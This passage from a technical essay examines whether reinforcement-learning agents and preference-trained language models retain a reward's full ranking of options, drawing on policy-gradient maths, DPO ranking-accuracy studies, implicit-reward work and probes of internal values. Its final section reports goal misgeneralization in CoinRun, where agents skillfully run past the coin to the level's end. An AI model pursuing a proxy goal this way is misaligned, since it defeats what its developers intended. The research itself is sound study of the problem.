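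The learning rate α determines how far the entry moves. The online notes *Q-Learning* point out that only the entry for the action just taken changes.

At the junction an episode ends after one choice, so each visit to B moves B's entry toward 6. If the entry starts at 0 and α is 0.1, it reaches 0.6 after one visit, 3.9 after ten and 5.97 after fifty. With enough visits to every room, the table approaches 10, 6, 3 and 0, which gives the full ordering of the rooms by coins and the correct differences between them.

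The convergence theorem for Q-learning guarantees that, in any finite Markov decision process, the entries approach the true values with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. This supports the inheritance claim much more than optimality alone could, but it depends on exploration. Suppose all entries start at 0, the agent always takes the corridor with the highest entry, and it happens to pick A first. A's entry rises to 1, so the agent keeps choosing A forever. Its policy is optimal, but the table has B, C and D tied at 0. If the entries had started at small random numbers, the table would rank B, C and D at random.

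Developers therefore make agents explore, often by having them take a random action with a small probability. If this probability is 10% and all four corridors are equally likely to be picked, the agent explores each of B, C and D in 2.5% of episodes. After 1,000 episodes, with about 25 visits to each, their entries are close to 5.6, 2.8 and 0. After 100 episodes, the agent could easily have visited B once and C four times. B's entry would then be 0.6 and C's would be 1.03, which is the wrong order, even though the agent already goes to A whenever it isn't exploring.

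After training, the operator usually turns exploration off, and the agent takes the action with the highest entry. The agent then holds a ranking that its behavior doesn't show, like the program that stored each corridor's expected return, but here training produced the numbers.

An accurate table does not necessarily rank actions by the best return they could lead to. Singh and colleagues distinguish off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn about actions the agent doesn't take, from on-policy algorithms, which learn only about the policy the agent is following, including its exploration. Suppose the second room off the hallway contains B, C and a pit that costs 100 coins. Q-learning values the right door at 6, because the best choice behind it is B. An on-policy algorithm whose agent acts at random one time in ten values the door at about 2.4, because the agent sometimes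 falls into the pit. It would rank the right door below a door that leads straight to 3 coins, while Q-learning would rank it above.

The finished agent may also lack the stored values. In actor-critic methods, a separate network called the critic estimates values to help train the policy, and developers can discard the critic after training. For example, the multi-agent experiments in *Vector Symbolic Policy Gradient* (2026) don't use the critic in the final evaluation. Many critics also estimate only how good a state is, not how good each action in it would be. Anything such an agent retains about inferior options must then be in its policy.

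### Policy gradients barely move the options they rarely try

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probability of each choice directly. The policy gives option *i* a score θᵢ, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

Training changes each logit in proportion to its effect on the average reward *J*, which is the sum of *p*ᵢ*r*ᵢ over all options. A small increase in θᵢ raises *p*ᵢ at rate *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) and lowers every other *p*ⱼ at rate *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ. The effect on the average reward is therefore

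$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_i}=p_i(1-p_i)\,r_i-\sum_{j\ne i}p_i\,p_j\,r_j=p_i\,(r_i-J)$$

An option's logit rises if its reward is above average and falls if it is below. The factor *p*ᵢ makes this change slow for options the policy rarely chooses, whatever their reward.

In practice, training estimates this gradient from sampled actions. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) shows that the sampled action's logit then moves in proportion to 1 − *p*, so a rare action's logit moves a lot when the agent samples it. But the agent seldom samples it, and the formula above gives the average update over many samples.

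A policy at a junction chooses among three corridors, with rewards of 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. It starts with probabilities of 50% for A, 5% for B and 45% for C, perhaps because of earlier training. The average reward is 0.525, so A's logit rises at a rate of 0.238 and C's falls at 0.236. B's logit falls at only 0.001, because its reward is just below average and the policy seldom picks it. C becomes less likely relative to B, but it starts out nine times as likely, and its logit falls more slowly as it gets rarer.

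We can solve this example exactly with a change of variables from Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They replace each logit with *v*ᵢ = e^(−θᵢ), so an option's probability is proportional to 1/*v*ᵢ. The difference between two options' values of *v* then grows in proportion to the difference in their rewards. If we scale the variables so that *v* starts at 1/*p*, which is 2 for A, 20 for B and 2.22 for C, we get

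$$v_B-v_A=18+0.5\,I,\qquad v_C-v_A=0.22+I$$

where *I* is the same for every option and increases throughout training. C's value of *v* grows faster than B's, but B starts almost 18 behind. The two options become equally likely only when *I* reaches 35.6. The logits also always add up to the same total, which gives us the remaining equation we need to find the probabilities at each stage.

| Training time | A | B | C | Average reward |
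|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0.525 |
| Until A reaches 90% | 90% | 2.4% | 7.6% | 0.912 |
| 10 times as long | 99% | 0.44% | 0.56% | 0.992 |
| 27 times as long | 99.6% | 0.19% | 0.19% | 0.997 |

When A reaches 90%, C is still three times as likely as B, although C gives no reward. If somebody closed A at this point and the logits stayed the same, the agent would go to C about 76% of the time. With steps of size 0.1, A reaches 90% after about 80 updates, but B doesn't overtake C until after about 2,200.

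### The order that endless training would produce

B does overtake C in the end, which counts in favor of the inheritance claim. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that *I* grows without limit, so the head starts of 18 and 0.22 eventually become negligible. Each losing option's *v* is then almost proportional to its shortfall from the best reward, and its probability is inversely proportional to that shortfall. B's shortfall is 0.5 and C's is 1, so B ends up twice as likely as C.

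The same result follows from how fast the logits fall. Once the average reward is close to 1, B's logit falls at a rate of about 0.5*p*_B and C's at about *p*_C. These rates are equal when B is twice as likely as C, and from then on the ratio of their probabilities stays constant.

For the four-corridor junction, where the shortfalls are 4, 7 and 10 coins, the probabilities of B, C and D approach the ratio 35 to 20 to 14 as they shrink toward zero. They come to reflect the whole reward ordering and even the gaps between the rewards. The strictly optimal policy that training approaches never goes to B, C or D, so it lacks this information. A trained softmax policy never quite becomes strictly optimal, so it could still contain it.

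But it would take a very long time. In the three-corridor example, B is only one and a half times as likely as C when A's probability has reached 99.97%. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that, with exact gradients, the gap between the average reward and the best possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of updates, and cannot shrink faster, apart from constant factors. With sampled choices, an agent at the crossover draws B and C about once each in 520 episodes, so chance strongly affects which is ahead. Training beyond the crossover could raise the average reward by only 0.003, and most developers would have stopped long before reaching it.

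The example also treats each option's logit as a separate parameter. In a neural network, all the logits depend on the same weights, so updates that make A more likely can raise or lower the logits of B and C for reasons unrelated to their rewards.

The available guarantees for sampled training concern the best option. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves, under certain conditions on how options share features, that the probability of the best option approaches 1 almost surely. This could happen with the inferior options in any order.

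Before it converges, a policy can even give the wrong option the highest probability. Mei and colleagues give an example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, in which the policy starts with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The average reward is 0.149, so the logit of the second-best option rises more than four times as fast as that of the best. The policy first shifts toward the second-best option, and then only a 0.1 difference in reward moves it toward the best. If the first two probabilities are swapped, it converges quickly. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a sequence of decisions in which, in many states, the best action's logit falls for a long time and stays below those of both alternatives, so a policy that stopped training during this stage would rank the best action last.

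The factor *p* also makes it hard to bring back an option whose probability has fallen close to zero. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a game in which a player wins by matching the opponent's choice of heads or tails. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time of the switch, a policy-gradient learner hardly ever plays tails, so its logit for tails rises slowly. If the game also has a third action that always loses, the learner's losses relative to the best fixed choice grow in proportion to the length of the game. Hedge, an algorithm whose updates lack the factor *p*, loses only a constant amount relative to that choice. Similarly, if corridor A were closed late in training, a policy-gradient agent would at first go mostly to C and would need more training to bring B back.

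### Ties that the reward doesn't break

If two options tie for best, the reward ordering ranks them equally, but training generally won't. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the option with the higher initial probability pulls further and further ahead. They leave open whether the other option's probability goes to zero, but in their model it does. The sum of the logits stays constant while the logits of the losing options fall without bound, so the leader's logit must rise without bound. Its *v* therefore goes to zero while the *v* of the other top option stays a fixed distance above it, so the leader's share of the choices approaches 100%.

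One of their experiments with Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, probably shows this effect. They trained the model to imitate a mixture of three characters, each of which answers questions labeled with years up to a cutoff and refuses later ones. The character with a 2024 cutoff made up 80% of the mixture, the one with a 2025 cutoff 15% and the one with a 2026 cutoff 5%. They then applied reinforcement learning to questions labeled 2025, on which the characters with 2025 and 2026 cutoffs earn the same reward. The model improved on those questions but still did badly on questions labeled 2026, as we would expect if training had favored the more common of those two characters.

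An agent trained this way would reliably choose one of two equally good options, and would therefore prefer it, only because that option had an early advantage.

### Training that stays close to a reference policy

Developers of language models often start from an existing model and penalize the policy for moving away from it. If the reference model gives option *i* probability *q*ᵢ, the training objective is

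$$\sum_i p_i\,r_i-\beta\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy is from the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, it must be impossible to gain by shifting a little probability from one option to another. This requires *r*ᵢ − β log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) to be the same for every option, so

$$p_i=\frac{q_i\,e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j q_j\,e^{r_j/\beta}}$$

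*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* derives the same kind of formula for agents that earn a bonus for randomness. This bonus corresponds to a reference that gives every option the same probability.

We can use the earlier starting probabilities of 50%, 5% and 45% as the reference. With the same rewards as before, the optimal policy depends on β:

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
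| 0.5 | 86.3% | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| 0.23 | 97.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 99.93% | 0.07% | 0.004% |

C stays more likely than B unless β is below 0.5/ln 9, or about 0.23. But even at β = 0.5, the reward's full ordering can be recovered by dividing each option's probability by its reference probability, which gives 1.73 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.23 for C. The logarithms of these ratios, multiplied by β, are 0.27, −0.23 and −0.73. They fall by exactly 0.5 from A to B and again from B to C, just as the rewards do.

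So the conclusion that optimal behavior reveals only the top of the ordering applies to policies that strictly maximize reward, not to the penalized optimum. In a single choice, that optimum reveals the order of all the options the reference might choose and the gaps between them. For sequences of choices, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove a similar result for agents with a bonus for randomness. Treating the logarithm of such an agent's policy as the reward gives the correct difference in expected return between any two policies, up to scale. We therefore know how the true reward ranks every policy, provided we also know the discount factor and where actions lead. The reward itself remains unknown, because potential shaping would change it without changing the agent's behavior.

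Penalized training can also approach its optimum faster. Mei and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, adding a bonus for randomness makes the remaining gap shrink exponentially with the number of updates, *t*, instead of in proportion to 1/*t*.

Some training methods pass through the same policies without an explicit penalty. A variant called the natural policy gradient drops the factor *p* from the logit updates. In *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025), its update multiplies each action's probability by e^(ηQ), where η is the step size and *Q* the action's value, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. In a single choice, *Q* is just the reward. After *k* steps of equal size, the policy is therefore the KL-penalized optimum for β = 1/(η*k*), with the starting policy as the reference, so stopping early has the same effect as a penalty.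 In our example, B overtakes C when A reaches 97.8%, compared with 99.6% in ordinary gradient training.

This is the best case for the view that training passes on the lower ranks, but it doesn't establish the inheritance claim. If someone closes A and we recompute the penalized optimum for B and C alone, with β still at 0.5, the odds between them stay the same, so the agent chooses C 77% of the time. This choice is correct under the objective, which counts closeness to the reference as well as reward. In effect, each option is worth *r* + β log *q*, which is −0.40 for C and −1.00 for B. An observer has to correct for the reference to recover the reward's ranking, but the agent makes no such correction when it chooses.

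All of this describes an exact optimum. Whether a trained language model comes close to it is an empirical question. If a model always generates its most probable continuation, anyone who sees only its answers also can't see how probable the alternatives were.

### Values inside trained networks

A network may also evaluate options internally in ways that its output probabilities don't show. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for such evaluations in three language models acting as agents. In one task, the models navigated five-by-five mazes, seeing only the neighboring cells at each step. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple formula that takes a network's internal activations as input, to predict how good each of the four possible moves was, measured by the distance that would remain to the goal on the part of the map seen so far.

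In 34% to 58% of the situations tested, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move while the model preferred a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%. In the second task, shopping on a simulated website, Luo and colleagues estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue from there 40 times. The probe was right and the model wrong in 40% to 44% of cases, and the reverse happened in 8% to 13%.

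A probe can be right even if the network doesn't use the information the probe reads. Luo and colleagues trained their probe on the correct values, but they could also read the map from the activations, so the probe might partly be working out the best move from the map. They point out that the probe still succeeded when the agent needed a detour and straight-line distance was misleading. When they shifted the activations in the probe's direction, the models' choices showed little consistent effect. Changes modeled on how activations naturally vary with value worked better, raising the smallest model's success rate on 100 test mazes from 14% to 30% and the largest model's from 59% to 68%. Some of this gain may have come from a safeguard that replaced moves into known obstacles with the valid move the probe scored highest.

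These results are good evidence that an agent's network can contain more than its choices reveal. They are weaker evidence about the order of the lower-ranked options, because the maze test checked only whether the probe put the best move first. In the shopping test, the probe ordered about 80% of product pairs correctly. But the values came from the researchers' definitions and the models' own continuations, not from a reward the models were trained on, so the study doesn't show that the models learned a reward's ranking from training.

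Values can even arise without any change to the weights. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B a simple game in which it chose left or right twice and then received a reward, with the record of earlier rounds in its prompt. Its choices fitted a Q-learning model better than one that considered only immediate rewards. Some internal features tracked the Q-values, and one had a correlation of 0.58 with the prediction error, the term in square brackets in the Q-learning update. Switching that feature off made the model play worse and less like a Q-learner. A language model may therefore rank options by the rewards described in its prompt, whatever reward its developers used in training.

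*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence from a network that did learn its task from a reward. It analyzes a network trained by reinforcement learning to solve Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network stores its planned moves in particular groups of activations. When Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly erased the memory of 59 such groups, the share of puzzles the network solved fell by 58%, compared with 11% for 37 other groups. They argue that these activations work somewhat like Q-values, because targets strengthen the routes that lead to them, obstacles weaken routes, and the network takes the stronger of two conflicting routes.

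The network doesn't keep both values for long, though. In a puzzle with two equally good routes for a box, both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. By the time the network acted, little of its evaluation of the rejected route remained. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for the suppression, both routes stayed active.

The activations also differ from the training reward by not reflecting a route's length. The reward subtracts 0.1 points for each step, so it ranks a longer route to the same target below a shorter one. The network builds its routes a few squares at a time, and the shorter one usually connects the box to the target first and suppresses the longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the network choose the longer of two routes. In ordinary puzzles, the network mostly takes the shorter route, which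 earns more reward, without storing a lower value for the longer one.

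## Whether language models rank the answers they do not give

A language model gives a probability to every possible answer, including answers it would almost never write. Researchers can therefore look for a ranking below the top answer without making any answers unavailable. They take two answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred, and calculate which the model was more likely to produce.

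Developers often train chat models on such pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, so that preferred answers tend to score higher. They then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. DPO compares inferior answers with one another, which training at the junction never required, so a DPO-trained model should be a good place to look for a ranking.

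### Ranking accuracy

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, made the first broad measurement of how language models rank answers. They defined ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the other. They tested open models of roughly seven billion parameters or fewer, such as GPT-2, Pythia, Mistral and OLMo. Four had received preference training: Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT, Tulu 2 7B DPO and Zephyr 7B DPO. The six datasets included conversations labeled by crowdworkers, Reddit comments ranked by votes, and answers rated by GPT-4.

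On most datasets, the preference-trained models scored below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing on pairs. The main exception was a synthetic dataset, where Zephyr scored 95% after a correction for length. This correction replaces an answer's probability with the average (geometric mean) probability of its tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. Without it, long answers tend to have low probabilities because more token probabilities are multiplied together.

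The table gives the results on Alpaca Farm, a dataset with several human votes per pair, next to an estimate of what perfect training would achieve.

| Model | Length-normalized | Median ideal | Raw | Median ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

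Preference training had almost no effect on these scores. The version of Zephyr without DPO scored 54.5% with length normalization and 41.5% without it.

One dataset, UltraFeedback, has four answers per prompt, and Chen and colleagues counted a success only if the model put all four in the right order. Random guessing would succeed 1 time in 24, or 4.2% of the time. Every model scored lower than that, including the best one, Zephyr 7B DPO, at 3.5%.

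### What perfect training would achieve

Chen and colleagues calculate the ideal score from the penalized optimum described in the previous section. Let α be the share of raters who prefer answer *w* to answer *l*, and suppose the odds of a rater's vote depend only on the difference between the answers' rewards. A perfectly trained model π* then satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(w)}{\pi^*(l)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

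where β again sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model makes the worse answer 20 times as likely as the better one, and three out of four raters prefer the better one. If β is 1, the perfectly trained model still makes the worse answer almost seven times as likely. If β is 0.1, the votes multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and the better answer becomes nearly 3,000 times as likely.

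Chen and colleagues didn't know β for every model, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10 and reported the minimum, median and maximum. They treated a unanimous vote as odds of about a thousand to one.

The raw ideal scores are hard to reconcile with the formula. When β is 10, even a unanimous vote only doubles the odds. Yet Zephyr's lowest raw ideal is 90%, although the version without DPO ranks only 42% of pairs correctly. For both figures to hold, nearly half of all pairs would have to be in the wrong order by a factor of less than two, which seems implausible for answers that are dozens of words long. The length-normalized ideals apply the formula to averages per token, while the training objective concerns whole answers. Both columns are therefore rough guides. But if β is 0.01, a three-to-one vote multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴⁷, so a perfectly trained model should correct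 most errors.

### Why DPO rarely corrects a wrong order

To see why actual training falls short, we can look at DPO's loss for a single pair:

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(m+c)\big),\qquad m=\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi(l)},\qquad c=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}$$

Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A positive *c* means that the reference model has the pair in the wrong order. Before training, *m* equals −*c*, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69, for every pair. The model has the right order once *m* is at least zero, so the loss must fall to −log σ(β*c*) or below, which is Chen and colleagues' theorem.

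With β at 0.1, a pair that the reference model gets wrong by a factor of 20 is ordered correctly once its loss falls below 0.55. If *c* is 40, the loss has to fall below 0.018. Progress also slows, because the gradient with respect to *m* is proportional to σ(−β(*m* + *c*)), which drops from 0.5 at the start to 0.018 when the order becomes correct.

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO, three times each. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, fewer than 10% of the pairs of answers that started in the wrong order had switched by the time the loss on held-out data was lowest. Training had mostly widened the margin on pairs already in the right order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

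### What raw probability measures

One of the pairs that were hardest for Pythia to learn comes from a conversation about choosing a private internet service, just after the user says they will check some reviews. The preferred answer is a long paragraph of further advice, and the rejected answer is "You're welcome." The reference model gave the short answer more than 10¹⁹⁸ times the probability of the long one.

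Advice can be worded in countless ways, so any particular paragraph of it is very unlikely, even if the model often gives advice of some kind. A reply that ends the conversation can therefore be far more probable than that paragraph even if the model has no strong preference for ending the conversation. Raw probabilities only let us compare two exact texts, but we usually want to compare two kinds of answer. Preferred answers are often longer, which probably explains why the raw scores on Alpaca Farm are below 50%.

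Length normalization removes only part of the problem, because a stock phrase still has a higher probability per token than an unusual but better one. Chen and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how to sample answers from length-normalized probabilities, so these scores don't describe how the model behaves. They present ranking accuracy as a way to study training, not as a measure of a model's quality.

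Ranking accuracy is also an imperfect test of the inheritance claim, because it compares the model with human raters, while the claim is about the reward used in training. An RLHF model could rank answers exactly as its reward model does and still score badly if that ranking differs from the raters'.

Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure how good the model's own answers are. Chen and colleagues compared it with the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the reference model's. Early in DPO training, the two rose together. As the model moved further from its reference, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. Researchers still use ranking accuracy to track training, but *AMaPO* (2025) notes that it predicts performance only while the model stays within a certain distance of its reference.

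### Rankings in the change of probability

Answers can instead be ranked by the ratio of their probability to their reference probability, which recovers the reward's ordering at the penalized optimum. The logarithm of this ratio, multiplied by β, is the answer's implicit reward. Dividing by the reference probability cancels much of the effect of length and fluency, since these affect both models. The ratio is also closer than the raw probability to what DPO trains, because the loss on a pair falls below log 2 when the preferred answer has the higher ratio.

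The two measures can disagree, as they did for B and C under a strong penalty. Chen and colleagues consider raw probability more important in practice because the model generates its answers from it.

The ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability before can accurately rank answers that the model never gives. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia 1B on pairs of routes through a graph. The preferred route in each pair was a Hamiltonian cycle, which visits every point once and returns to the start. On new graphs, the implicit reward, which is computed from this ratio, was higher for the correct route in 99.3% of pairs, yet the model couldn't generate a single correct route. They also prove that accurate ranking doesn't require the probability of correct answers to grow by more than a constant factor,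 so that probability may stay close to zero.

This result supports the view that training can teach a model how to rank answers below the best one. But the model had been trained on many pairs of the same kind, so the result doesn't show that it would rank answers that were never compared in training.

### How far the implicit ranking generalizes

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares how well implicit rewards generalize with how well explicit reward models do, which compute a score from the network's internal activations. The two differed little on data like the training data. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, and the implicit reward's accuracy fell by 3% on average and by up to 7%.

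Razin and colleagues found a much larger failure when they changed only the wording. They trained four models to favor answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. The implicit reward ranked the original answers correctly every time but ranked paraphrases correctly only about 2% of the time, while explicit reward models ranked all the paraphrases correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so training had reversed the implicit reward's order of the paraphrases.

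They trace the difference to how each score changes during training. When an update raises an answer's score in an explicit reward model, it also raises the scores of answers with similar internal representations, whatever their wording. With the implicit reward, the effect of an update also depends on the specific tokens, so it can lower the score of an answer that means the same as the preferred one.

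In a simplified setting with one-token answers and fixed internal representations, Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit reward never learns to rank tokens missing from the training pairs. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two tokens in a pair, so training changes only those two scores. Two unseen tokens therefore keep the order they had in the reference model, however long training continues.

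Larger tests on six models gave more mixed results. The figures are the average share of pairs that each kind of reward ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
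| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did better when models trained on chat had to rank answers in mathematics and code, so it doesn't always generalize worse. But the drop from 97.2% to 51.5% shows that an implicit ranking can fail completely on a different form of the same subject.

### Different routes from comparisons to a policy

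DPO can get the order wrong even with unlimited, accurate data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three answers whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities in the ratio e^θ : e^(−θ) : 1. θ starts at zero, so all three answers are equally likely at first.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers. DPO raises θ to put the first above the third, which also lowers the probability of the second, the best of the three. With β at 10 and only this pair in the data, θ ends at 0.1, and the probabilities are 36.7%, 30.1% and 33.2%. The best answer now ranks last, and the average reward has fallen from 2 to 1.97.

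RLHF with an accurate reward model would instead lower θ, because this raises the average reward. The second answer then correctly ranks highest, but the third now ranks above the first, which has a higher reward. This policy can't represent the full reward ordering at any value of θ, so even the best training can get only the top answer right. Real networks have far more parameters, but they also share them among far more answers.

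Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out when RLHF or DPO has the advantage. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the optimum, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. If the policy can represent the optimum but the reward model can't represent the true reward, DPO does at least as well as RLHF, because RLHF loses information when it fits the reward model.

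They also show that a separate reward model can be more accurate than DPO when data is limited. In their example, the reward depends on only *k* of *d* features. With *n* comparisons, the squared error of a suitable reward model shrinks roughly as *k* log *d*/*n*, while DPO's shrinks only as *d*/*n*. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, DPO's error is about 14 times larger, ignoring constants. DPO's task is harder because each token's probability must also reflect the value of what could follow it, which depends on the reference model as well as the reward. In experiments with GPT-2 Large and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, the separate reward model was more accurate, as their analysis predicted.

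These results concern how well each method recovers the reward. The three-answer example shows that a policy trained on an accurate reward model can still rank inferior answers incorrectly.

### Scoring an agent's steps

The best recent evidence that a model trained by reinforcement learning encodes more than its top choice comes from language models that act as agents. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) give each token an agent produces a score called the progress advantage, which is the log of the ratio between the token's probability under the trained model and its probability under a reference model. They prove that, at the exact penalized optimum, β times this score equals the action's advantage. The advantage is how much better the action is than the policy's average action in that situation, with the penalty included. The result holds even when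 chance affects what happens next.

In one test, each model attempted a task eight times, and the researchers selected the attempt with the highest score. The tasks came from four benchmarks that involve shopping, customer service and other tool use. The table gives average success rates.

| Selection | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempt | 33.1% | 54.7% |
| Attempt with the highest progress advantage | 38.8% | 62.1% |
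| Any of the eight succeeded | 45.4% | 67.5% |

The score therefore captured more than half of the possible improvement over an average attempt for Qwen and just under half for Gemma. It also beat dedicated reward models on average. But on one benchmark, AgentDojo, both models did better by always generating their most probable token than by using this score to choose among eight attempts.

Oh and colleagues also tested whether the score could separate successful attempts from failures at airline customer service. For four models, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 72% to 87% of the time. When Gemma scored attempts by two other models, the figures were 75% and 73%, so the score also carried information about behavior Gemma had not produced. Raw probability gave low scores to some correct tool calls, probably because such strings are rare in ordinary text,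 while the ratio gave them positive scores.

The theorem explains these results only loosely. It assumes that training reached its optimum, which Oh and colleagues acknowledge is hard to check for public models. They usually had to use a base model as the reference, so the ratio also reflects other training between the two versions. They extend the argument to algorithms that only limit how far the policy moves, but the extension requires the policy to stay close to the original reference. These algorithms usually limit each update relative to a recent version of the policy, so many small updates can add up to a large change. They also chose the best way of combining token scores for each task, although they report that one fixed method still beat the alternatives.

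In a more controlled experiment, they trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on two puzzle games, Sokoban and FrozenLake, so they knew the true reference. For each of 64 new Sokoban puzzles, they used the score to select one of 128 attempts, and the selected attempt always succeeded. When they used a different base model as the reference, selecting by score beat random selection by only 4.1 percentage points. In FrozenLake, where moves sometimes fail by chance, the score helped but fell far short of perfect selection.

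Implicit rewards have done worse at finding errors in mathematical reasoning. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), an implicit reward model scored 23.8 to 25.4 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of locating incorrect steps, depending on whether the method scored everything up to a step or just the step itself. This doesn't contradict the agent results, because the model was not simply a by-product of reinforcement learning, but it suggests that a useful score for whole attempts may be a poor guide to individual steps.

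## Choices between options that training never compared

Answer probabilities are indirect evidence, because they concern options that the model mostly doesn't take. Researchers can also offer a trained agent two options that it never had to choose between in training and see which one it takes. If the agent had learned the reward's whole ordering, it would take the option with the higher return.

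### A coin that is no longer at the end of the level

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, which is the only reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin always stood against the wall at the right end. The training therefore fitted both a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level. In the test levels, they put the coin at a random place that the agent could reach.

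The reward clearly orders the test trajectories, giving 10 points to one that collects the coin and nothing to one that only reaches the end. But the agent generally ran past the coin to the end, dodging obstacles as skillfully as before. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues something other than what earns reward.

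Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* training on 100,000 levels and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, but the coin often lies on the way, so an agent can collect it without seeking it. A policy that chose at random among three ways of moving right collected it in 55.50% of levels, and the trained agent's small lead could come from its skill at staying alive. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right wall with the coin just behind it. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agent missed the coin less often than that, so the coin may have had some influence on its behavior.

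In this experiment, preferences mostly didn't match the reward for this pair of options. The experiment is weak evidence about completeness because it tests only one kind of choice.

The agent may never have learned to recognize the coin as a separate object. If so, it made a mistake about what was in front of it and didn't rank the end of the level above the coin. The experiment can't fully exclude this, but Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's critic, the part of the system that training had fitted most directly to the reward. They compared its estimates of future reward for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

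The critic's ordering also differed from the agent's behavior. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest estimate just before the wall, where the coin used to be. The agent went straight through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it reached it. Training on a single reward had produced a critic that favored the wall and a policy that favored moving right, and neither favored the coin.

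### How much variety training needs

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agents went for it far more often in the test, and more randomization increased this further. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original failure and then trained an agent with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level. This agent could handle coins anywhere in the level, although it had never seen one in the left or middle part.

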